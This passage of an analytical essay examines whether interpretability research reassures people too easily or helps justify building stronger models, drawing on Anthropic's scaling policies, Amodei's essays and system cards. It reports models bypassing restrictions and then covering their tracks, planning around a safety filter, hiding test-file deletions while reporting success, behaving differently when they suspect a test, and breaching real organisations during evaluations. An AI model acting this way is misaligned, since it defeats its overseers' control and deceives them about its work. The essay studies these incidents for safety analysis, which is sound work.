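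Some of the mistakes people made in experiments on ordinary explanations could easily occur with mechanistic findings too. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that users over-generalised from explanations and were overconfident when they misread them. Users were also more likely to misread explanations that were easy to understand. A feature labelled "deception" is very easy to understand, and a reader could readily assume that it responds to every kind of deception when researchers may have checked it on only a few.

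Mechanistic findings may be even harder for readers to check. A doctor with a heatmap also has the patient's X-ray and can form an independent opinion. Someone who reads that a deception feature stayed inactive during testing has nothing comparable to examine and usually has to trust the researchers' tools. Bansal's participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which may be why those who judged book reviews became wary. A safety team makes far fewer release decisions and might never find out that it approved a model with a hidden fault.

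On the other hand, interpretability researchers know their methods' weaknesses much better than a crowd worker knows a text classifier's. Many of the strongest criticisms of features, probes and circuits come from within the field. Researchers also have more time. Participants in Bansal's experiment spent about 17 seconds on a review, while a safety team can spend weeks on a model, compare several kinds of evidence and ask a sceptical colleague to look for mistakes. But expertise doesn't fully protect against misplaced trust, as Kaur's data scientists show, and interpretability researchers had to discover the illusions in their own methods before they could warn others.

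Boards and senior executives are probably more like the lay participants, and they may see only a summary. The experiments paid crowd workers more for being accurate, but a company that has spent heavily on a model earns more by releasing it, so its executives have a reason to welcome a reassuring finding and question an alarming one.

Researchers could test these groups by asking them to decide, using short safety reports, whether to release several models, some with planted faults. Some reports would include interpretability findings, others would include none, and a third version could include false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did something similar, giving clinicians explanations with the contributions of different factors shuffled at random and not telling them. If genuine findings made people approve more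 sound models and fewer faulty ones, the findings would be improving judgement. If even the false findings made people approve more models of both kinds, that would be direct evidence of false assurance.

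## Is interpretability progress used to justify building stronger models?

A company can use interpretability to justify building stronger AI models in three ways. It can promise that interpretability tools will be ready in time, claim that it has used them to show that a particular model is safe, or argue that safety researchers need the strongest models to work on. Critics tend to attack all three arguments together, although evidence against one may not refute the others.

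| Argument | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Tools that expose dangerous tendencies will be ready before models become powerful enough to need them | Very powerful models arrive while the tools still miss many of the faults that researchers plant in tests |
| Finding | The tools have shown that this model is safe enough to release or build on | Another test, or an accident, reveals a serious fault that the tools missed |
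| Need for access | Safety researchers must study the strongest models, so a company that cares about safety has to build them | Research on weaker models works just as well, or researchers can study the strongest models without their employer building any |

Amodei made the promise most fully, in the 2025 essay discussed below. Andreessen Horowitz probably came closest to the finding argument when it told lawmakers that the industry had solved the black box problem, but it was opposing regulation, not defending a particular model. Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence when it judges its own models. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to certain customers, it listed precautions in training, alignment assessments (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), internal monitoring and security controls.

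Anthropic has long argued that safety research needs access to strong models. In its March 2023 strategy statement, it said that some serious safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

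This argument is plausible for some research, since researchers can't study how scheming works inside a model that is too weak to scheme. But it is weaker for interpretability than for some other safety work. Amodei himself wrote in 2025 that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. The argument also leaves open who has to build the models. In 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. If that works, people could examine the strongest models closely without working for a company that is racing to build them.

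### Amodei's race

Amodei's 2025 essay starts from the premise that the forces driving AI are too powerful to stop, but that people can influence what companies build first and how they release it ("We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it"). He traces many of AI's risks to the opacity of models. A deceptive model would hide its deception, so judging it by its behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also can't list all the tricks that would get a model to reveal dangerous information, and they learn of each one only when someone finds it. A tool that showed what happens inside a model could help with both problems.

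Dario Amodei's own forecasts suggest that the "MRI for AI" will be late. He expected it within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years earlier.

Amodei described this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and proposed three ways to help interpretability win. He wanted more researchers to work on it. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, though he thought it too early to require the tests themselves. Finally, he argued that export controls on chips to China could give democracies a one- or two-year lead and let them use part of it to improve interpretability before going further. Even if they used two full years for this, very powerful AI could still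 arrive in 2028 or 2029, before the earliest date he gave for the MRI.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting that goal would nearly close the gap, but the date is hard to reconcile with his estimate of 5–10 years for the MRI. Perhaps the goal concerned ordinary faults, while the MRI would also have to work on very advanced models. Amodei does not explain the difference. He does say that the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes some problems easier to diagnose.

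Amodei's essay therefore does little to justify building stronger models, since it warns that the interpretability tools may not be ready. The case for continuing assumes that nobody can stop AI development. If so, companies will build the models whether or not interpretability succeeds. But if development can be stopped, the dates Amodei gives are a good reason to slow it down.

He comes close to this conclusion when he calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, but he doesn't add that companies should not build them until they understand them. His standard is also easy to meet, because researchers already understand a little and so are not "totally" ignorant.

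In a footnote, Amodei doubts that even companies within democracies could slow down to address risk, and compares the attempt to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He thinks slowing down would become just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He expects interpretability to be the most likely source of that evidence, so on his view it could also give people a reason to stop building.

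Companies could also make interpretability less reliable by using it in training. In another footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam and warns developers against training models directly on its results, because a model could then learn to produce results that look good. He adds that even consulting it too often during training would gradually weaken it. Commercial pressure could make this advice hard to follow, especially since he also says that Anthropic will use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

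### Does any company rule depend on an interpretability result?

Anthropic is the company most likely to have such a rule, because Amodei says its founders made interpretability central to its direction. It considered one in September 2023, when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had not yet written the requirements for the policy's fourth safety level, which was meant for models much more dangerous than those of the time, but it suggested that they might include using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Amodei wrote in 2025 that such tests would probably be key to how Anthropic tested and deployed models at that level.

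The policy already had a general condition that such a test could have helped to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

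Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's plan for models that could automate the work of large research teams includes alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". For the same models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but it does not say that the argument must use interpretability. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether Anthropic's risk assessment is good enough. An interpretability result could influence their decision, but the policy does not specify any result that would permit or block a release.

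Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. None of the changes Anthropic lists for versions 3.1 to 3.3 makes a decision depend on interpretability, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same main sections.

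Anthropic justifies the new approach partly by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because a company that paused would keep its existing models and could continue studying them, although the results might become less relevant as competitors moved ahead.

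The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the change leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The personal defence *responsible scaling policy v3* replies that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had said it might do so if competitors did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice, but expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

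### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it expects to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The best evidence is a more modest goal that it set in February 2026 and planned to meet by 1 October. Its alignment assessments would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", according to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed or changed targets.

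A tool could do that by finding a few faults that ordinary tests miss, which is much easier than finding most of them. Yet Anthropic was only moderately confident that it could achieve the interpretability parts of the goal, though highly confident about the rest. It also warned that applying the techniques to new frontier models might take longer than the time available before release. An analysis finished after a release cannot have justified it, but the warning also suggests that Anthropic was prepared to release models without waiting for the analysis.

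In a 19 October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said it was retiring the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. This shows that the company uses the tools, but not how often they reveal something that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. More of that testing would help show how many faults its methods miss.

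The 2027 goal is hard to check because Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". Anthropic could make it testable by planting, say, 100 varied faults in a set of models and having two teams that knew nothing about the faults look for them, one with interpretability tools and one without. If the team with the tools found 80 and the other found 70, the 80 would support the claim that Anthropic can detect most problems, but interpretability's contribution would be only the ten extra faults.

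Anthropic says in the same roadmap that its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Amodei expected very powerful AI around then, but his range for the MRI starts in 2030.

### Does the promise buy time for scaling?

Some critics doubt that the promised tools will ever arrive. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied to Amodei in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, the month after his essay appeared. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. A large model fills terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

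Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record. In 2023, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and conclude that people planning strategy should assume it will not work out.

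Unusual cases do pose a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a model has no dangerous tendencies. But the demand for a complete explanation is too strict, because a useful safety tool might only need to answer one question, such as whether a model is lying. "Roughly nonexistent" is also an overstatement, since some teams in Anthropic's exercise with a planted flaw made good use of interpretability tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an outside history, does support part of their account. It describes tens of millions of dollars going into the field after its early successes, followed by renewed confusion in 2024–2025, just when Amodei felt that researchers were on the verge of a breakthrough.

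Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns across many neurons and use those patterns to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he has an interest in the comparison. Representation engineering also involves studying a model's internals, and they suggest that an "MRI for AI" might look more like this than like a map of circuits. If they are right, a different kind of interpretability could fulfil Amodei's promise.

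Their essay does not accuse companies of using the promise to gain time for scaling (training ever larger and more capable models). That accusation would be true only if someone who would have restrained a company held back because they expected better tools. For instance, a legislator might postpone a law, or a worried employee might decide not to resign. There seems to be no documented case of either. In 2025, Amodei did advise governments not to require interpretability tests, but his reason was that the tests were too immature, which is unlikely to reassure people that the problem is under control.

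The promise might also help a company indirectly, by attracting staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. If interpretability is one of those practices, it helps Anthropic recruit people, some of whom may work on making models stronger. Amodei doesn't say which practices he means, so this is only a possibility.

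Proponents answer that companies would build stronger models anyway, and Google DeepMind provides some evidence for this. In March 2025, its researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including a test in which a simpler method was better at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Google still kept developing more capable models, so optimism about sparse autoencoders was evidently not its reason for doing so.

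OpenAI has made a more cautious promise. When it published its own research on sparse autoencoders in June 2024, it hoped interpretability would one day give strong assurances about how powerful models behave, but it gave no date. Neither company seems to have argued as explicitly as Amodei that interpretability is in a race with AI.

But even if someone will build stronger models, one company's choices may still affect how soon they arrive. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks this is worth accepting because a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate and a company in second place can also set an example.

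Proponents also say that interpretability exposes how little anyone understands, which should make people more careful. It has exposed some of this, since interpretability researchers discovered many of the illusions in their own methods, but whether it makes companies more careful is less clear. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets in July that nobody had asked them to attack. He called this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He had expected interpretability to provide the "smoking gun", but neither of these reasons came from looking inside a model.

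His change of mind counts against the simplest version of the critics' charge, that interpretability is a standing excuse to go faster. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he listed interpretability among the things companies could improve with the extra time. In 2025 he had argued mainly that interpretability research should speed up because the tools were immature. Now he also saw their immaturity as a reason to slow the development of models.

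In November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed laws including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

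## Have interpretability findings raised or lowered concern about released models?

Interpretability findings have mostly raised concern about released models, although critics fear that interpretability will reassure people too easily. Most of the main findings that developers published about their own models in 2025 and 2026 gave readers a new reason to worry, but the developers usually released the models anyway.

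The table lists the main findings. Nearly all come from Anthropic, so they show one company's practice better than the industry's. The last column gives what happened next, which the finding did not always cause. One of the methods, the activation verbalizer, is a language model that researchers train to describe a model's internal activity in plain English.

| Date and model | Method | Finding | Concern | What followed |
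|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, OpenAI research models | SAE and steering | A "toxic persona" feature made models misbehave far beyond the topic of their bad training | Raised, but with a remedy | No release to decide on |
| September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Features and steering | Internal signs of recognising tests; suppressing them led to more misbehaviour | Raised | General release |
| April 2026, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview | SAE and activation verbalizer | Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during misconduct | Raised | Changes to training; limited release, for other reasons |
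| April 2026, training of Mythos Preview | SAE features used as alarms | Some training episodes involved snooping or getting round restrictions | Raised | Fixes to some training problems |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Activation verbalizer | Unspoken suspicion of being tested in about 29% of test transcripts | Raised somewhat | Anthropic still relied on the tests |
| April 2026, early version of Mythos Preview | Steering | Suppressing that suspicion led to little extra deception or power-seeking | Lowered | Anthropic cited the result in its risk report |
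| June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 | Analysis of internal activity | The model represented some actions as transgressive while taking them | Raised | General release as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse |

### Which findings get published?

A company that checks a deception feature and finds it inactive has little to write about, so it may never publish the result. Journalists also prefer alarming findings. Suppose a company runs 20 internal checks and four reveal a problem. If it publishes those four and two of the 16 reassuring results, two-thirds of its published findings will be alarming, compared with a fifth of all its checks.

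Companies may also face pressure in the other direction, to withhold or play down findings that could embarrass them or delay a release. Outsiders can rarely tell when this happens because they cannot inspect a closed model's internals. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the transparency and verifiability of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but does not test the models. The table therefore cannot show how often inspection finds problems.

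### Two findings from 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models to give wrong answers on a narrow subject, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called "emergent misalignment". Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that, in ordinary text, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning this feature up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely repaired the misaligned models.

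This finding could worry or reassure a reader. It showed that the effects of a small amount of bad training could spread, but it also gave developers a possible early warning and a repair that takes few resources. The researchers had deliberately trained the models badly, so the result did not show that any released product had the problem.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system card reporting that features linked to fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more in some tests, so its good results may have depended partly on recognising the tests. The model sometimes said it thought it was being tested, so its answers already hinted at this recognition. The suppression experiment added evidence that the recognition affected its behaviour.

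### Misconduct by early versions of Mythos Preview

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. Typically, the model hit an obstacle and bypassed a restriction to finish its task. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, it also tried to hide what it had done. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during some of these episodes.

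In one cover-up, the model created a workaround to edit files it had no permission to edit, and designed it to remove itself afterwards. The model described the removal as tidiness, but interpretability tools added information that this explanation left out. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model worked, and the activation verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection".

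In the other, the model had been told not to read certain records. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task and used it. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the broad search was an accident. Features for cheating became active only once the answer appeared. The model then widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. It wrote in its visible reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a human reader could have caught this cover-up without looking inside the model.

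Anthropic concluded from such features that the early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. This is plausible for the two cover-ups, where several kinds of evidence agree, but a third case shows that a feature's label is uncertain evidence of awareness. After a safety filter blocked one of its actions, the model planned a way round the filter. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the activation verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model treated its plan as legitimate. Anthropic interpreted the features as representing the act of getting round a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong. A concealment feature could be similarly ambiguous in other episodes.

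In steering experiments, researchers took an episode in which the model searched for passwords and other credentials, and increased the activity of a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The model searched less and often refused to continue. Lowering the feature's activity also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered looking for credentials and used ordinary means instead. The feature seems to carry both the idea of a risky action and a warning against it. A monitor that treated the feature's activity as proof of bad intent would sometimes penalise the process that restrains the model.

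When researchers strengthened patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Someone who saw only that a model's internal state looked "calm" might therefore wrongly conclude that it was less likely to act destructively.

Anthropic changed its training several times with these behaviours in mind, and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. Interpretability probably deserves only part of the credit. The researchers had trouble tracing changes in behaviour during training to particular internal mechanisms. In some cases they had more success searching the training data for key phrases, which turned up examples that had directly rewarded similar conduct.

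### When inspection came first

In these episodes, people noticed the misconduct first and then looked inside the model. Anthropic also looked for problems in training transcripts by starting with the model's internal features. Researchers chose features linked to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts, and regularly checked how strongly each activated in samples of the transcripts. They flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, such as fiction with a deceitful character, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

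The filtering is essential because a top-1% threshold flags ordinary transcripts by design. If a company monitored 100 independent features, a typical transcript's chance of triggering at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real features overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a raw count of alarms would still be weak evidence about a model's safety.

In one flagged episode, the model looked for files that specified how its work would be scored. In another, the task required it to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but the researchers worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this system had exposed.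 This is the clearest example in the table of an internal finding changing what a developer did.

The company did not use the features directly as a training signal, a practice that Amodei had warned against in 2025.

Inspection also revealed possible reasoning about graders, the programs or people that score a model's work. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file although its instructions forbade changing such files, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned grading, but the activation verbalizer's output did for about 10% of the tokens. The SAE showed no feature for awareness of graders. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This may be right, but then the absence of a feature from this SAE would be weak evidence in other investigations too. The researchers did not test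 whether the apparent reasoning about graders had affected the model's actions.

### Was Mythos Preview suspicious of its tests?

Anthropic wrote in its summary that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The figure changes when the same data are counted by turn or by investigation. Of the model's individual turns, 7.6% showed awareness of a test and 9.4% were ambiguous. A majority of full investigations, which could contain several conversations, showed some unspoken awareness, though some of these ended with a "debrief" that discussed evaluation more openly. A company could therefore accurately quote 7.6% to reassure readers, while a critic could also accurately quote "a majority".

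As a control, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company. Seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness of a test. This suggests that the activation verbalizer does not indicate test awareness indiscriminately, but also that the model distinguishes tests from real work fairly well, which would make the tests unreliable if it behaved differently in them. The two samples had different content, so subject matter may explain part of the gap. Anthropic noted that false suspicion might be more common in high-stakes real use.

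The researchers also built a second tool, a probe made from matched prompts, some of which stated that the situation was a test. They found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, so it did little to settle the matter. Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can invent details. It considers repeated mentions of a concept solid evidence but has not published how often the verbalizer wrongly detects suspicion or misses it.

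The more useful experiment suppressed patterns linked to test awareness in an early version of the model and then repeated the behavioural tests. Cooperation with misuse increased the most. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally did.

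This is the most reassuring interpretability result in the table, and the researchers got it by changing the model rather than by reading a label. Its main weakness is that they may have suppressed only part of what the model used to recognise tests. They also had to keep the steering weak, because stronger steering made the model's output degenerate.

### How much weight did the risk report give interpretability?

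A company can publish an alarming finding in one document and use a reassuring one to justify its conclusions in another. For Mythos Preview, those conclusions are in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which argues that the model was unlikely to cause serious harm through its own actions. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update uses interpretability to support this conclusion in three places.

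| Question | What interpretability contributed | Weight | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were recent models hiding bad goals? | Inspection gave further reassurance | Small | Anthropic had done only a "limited amount" |
| Did awareness of tests make the tests misleading? | Suppressing it revealed little extra behaviour relevant to the main risks | Second to data from real internal use | No direct evidence that the method would reliably detect the problem, and no use in the most realistic tests |
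| Could the model corrupt the training data of its successors? | Better future tools should make this harder | Part of a "weak" factor | The argument depends on expected progress |

The third use resembles the promise that interpretability will be ready in time, but Anthropic gave it little weight. Its April argument relied mostly on experience with earlier models, checks on training, behavioural tests, monitoring and evidence that the model was bad at keeping secrets. Anthropic's earlier case on sabotage, in its February *Risk Report* (2026), also began with past models and the incentives in training before turning to the alignment assessment. Removing the interpretability results would weaken the April argument, especially on awareness of tests, but would not defeat it.

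If the rating gave false assurance, interpretability was probably not the main cause. A more obvious weakness in the wider assessment was that a model could pass Anthropic's audit while misbehaving under conditions the company considered plausible in real use. To test its auditing methods, Anthropic had trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although earlier exercises had gone better and the company's monitoring did catch it.

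Inspecting models' internals may become more important if their written reasoning becomes less revealing. A technical error exposed the reasoning text to the reward signal in 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and such exposure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Mythos Preview also completed secret side tasks undetected slightly more often than earlier models when it reasoned at length, though its success rate on one such test was only about 3.8%.

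In the first version of the *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026), Anthropic wrote that it needed faster progress to keep risks low and believed it had "an achievable path to doing so". Three days later, it limited this claim to significant improvement on at least the kinds of failure it had found in Mythos Preview, whereas the original claim had also covered problems that nobody had yet identified.

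Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, challenged the claim that the assessment would probably have detected a model with consistently bad goals. The critique opens by quoting Anthropic's conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", but omits the qualification "with moderate confidence", which immediately precedes it in the risk report. Its author also thought that errors in current assessments were not yet critical, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

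### Mythos 5 and the general release of Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because of its strength in cybersecurity, including its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major software. The company offered it to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. The concealment features therefore cannot explain why Anthropic withheld the model, although a reader could easily connect the two because they appear in the same system card.

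In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to the public. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". In behavioural tests, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

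Fable 5's new safeguards mainly block requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. They make the model harder to misuse, but they do not directly stop it from taking reckless shortcuts during ordinary tasks. Anthropic could reasonably argue that such shortcuts were rare and the risk acceptable, but it could not claim that the new safeguards had solved the problem its interpretability researchers described.

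In the alignment passage of its launch post, Anthropic wrote that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the system card for the rest. The company did not use interpretability to reassure customers there, but someone who read only this passage would not have learned about the transgression finding. Omitting an alarming result is a different problem from the one critics usually describe, which is exaggerating a comforting one.

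### From "very low" to "low"

In the executive summary of the first edition of its June system card, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "low". On 25 June, it corrected this to "very low" to match the detailed section of the same document. Five days later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic gave that model the same rating but noted that the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

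Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low" in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In July, the company had disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The evaluations dated back to April, before the company rated Mythos 5.

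Earlier inspection had pointed to a related tendency. In both the April and June findings, models pushed past limits to complete a task while representing the action as risky or forbidden. But Anthropic already knew about this tendency from the models' behaviour, and it had kept the "very low" rating after seeing the internal evidence. Neither system card presents the internal findings as a warning that a model might attack a real organisation during a test.

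The breaches may also have had a different cause. Features for transgression might become active in a model that knowingly attacks a real target, but a model that wrongly believes everything around it is part of a test may attack one without representing the attack as wrong. Signs of test awareness would then be more relevant than signs of guilt. Finding out whether this happened would require examining each case. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's August risk report, notes that the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident involving Mythos 5, in a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute.

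Limited coverage was also part of the problem. In April, Anthropic had acknowledged that its automated monitoring of internal use did not cover most evaluations, though it logged most of them for later investigation. Its published interpretability work on Mythos Preview had focused on training, internal coding sessions and alignment tests. A tool can work well on the transcripts researchers give it and still miss problems in those they never examine.

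The change of rating therefore does not clearly support either side. Interpretability had contributed little to the original rating, so it does not seem to have created the confidence that Anthropic later reduced. But it also did not provide a warning strong enough to change the rating before events did.

### Did the findings alarm people, and did that affect releases?

There is little evidence of how readers reacted to the interpretability findings themselves. Commentators mostly responded to the incidents or to the risk reports as a whole. SiliconANGLE's headline about the August report, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), mentioned the unreleased model before the safety concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, focused on timing in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had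 reviewed an early version of the model for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. The think tank concluded that companies should rely more on staged releases and live monitoring.

Alarming disclosures can also increase trust in the company that makes them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz called some of the information in the August report "rather alarming", but the report still left him with a moderately more positive view. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His reaction is reasonable, since candour is some evidence of good intentions, but candour is not evidence that the model is safe. A reader who confused the two could be falsely reassured by a finding meant as a warning.

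None of the findings in the table is known to have stopped or delayed a release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 went on general release despite findings that raised concern, and so did Fable 5.1, despite the higher risk rating. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post on Fable 5.1's system card, describes the model as clearly the most capable one publicly available when it came out.

That does not show that the releases were reckless. A disturbing finding can concern rare behaviour, and Mythos Preview's worst behaviour came from versions that Anthropic later retrained. Anthropic may also have judged correctly that the remaining risk was small. But outsiders cannot tell how bad an internal finding would have to be to change a release decision, because Anthropic has not specified a finding that would. It could make its use of interpretability easier to judge by naming such a finding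 before inspecting its next model.

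## Does a belief in better safety tools lead to more risk-taking?

Belief in better safety tools can lead to more risk-taking, and sometimes it should. A company that has a better tool, and knows how good it is, can reasonably attempt something more ambitious. The danger comes from companies that overrate their tools or take risks that fall on other people. No published study seems to have measured whether an AI company took more risk because of an interpretability result, so the evidence comes from economic models, a laboratory game and research on car safety.

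### Error, risk compensation and moral hazard

Suppose a company's executives let a model run the company's software unsupervised because they think a probe catches 90% of cases of deception. If it catches only 20%, they have made a factual mistake, and better evidence would change their minds.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected, and it doesn't require overestimating the protection. A company's executives might know exactly how good a probe is and decide that it makes letting the model work unsupervised worthwhile. They would then be giving up some of the added safety for a more useful product, which may be a good trade if the company bears the losses.

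Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. If the unsupervised model breaks into another firm's computers, that firm suffers much of the damage, so the executives may accept a risk they would reject if they had to bear all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm.

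The AI researcher David Krueger describes an extreme case in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes very profitable before it becomes trustworthy, a stage Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Someone might then make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, but the developer's own chance of dying is only one in a million.

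Better evidence can correct an error, and making companies pay for the harm they cause can reduce moral hazard. Neither would stop a well-informed company from taking more risk when it has better protection, and often there would be no reason to stop it.

### A worked example

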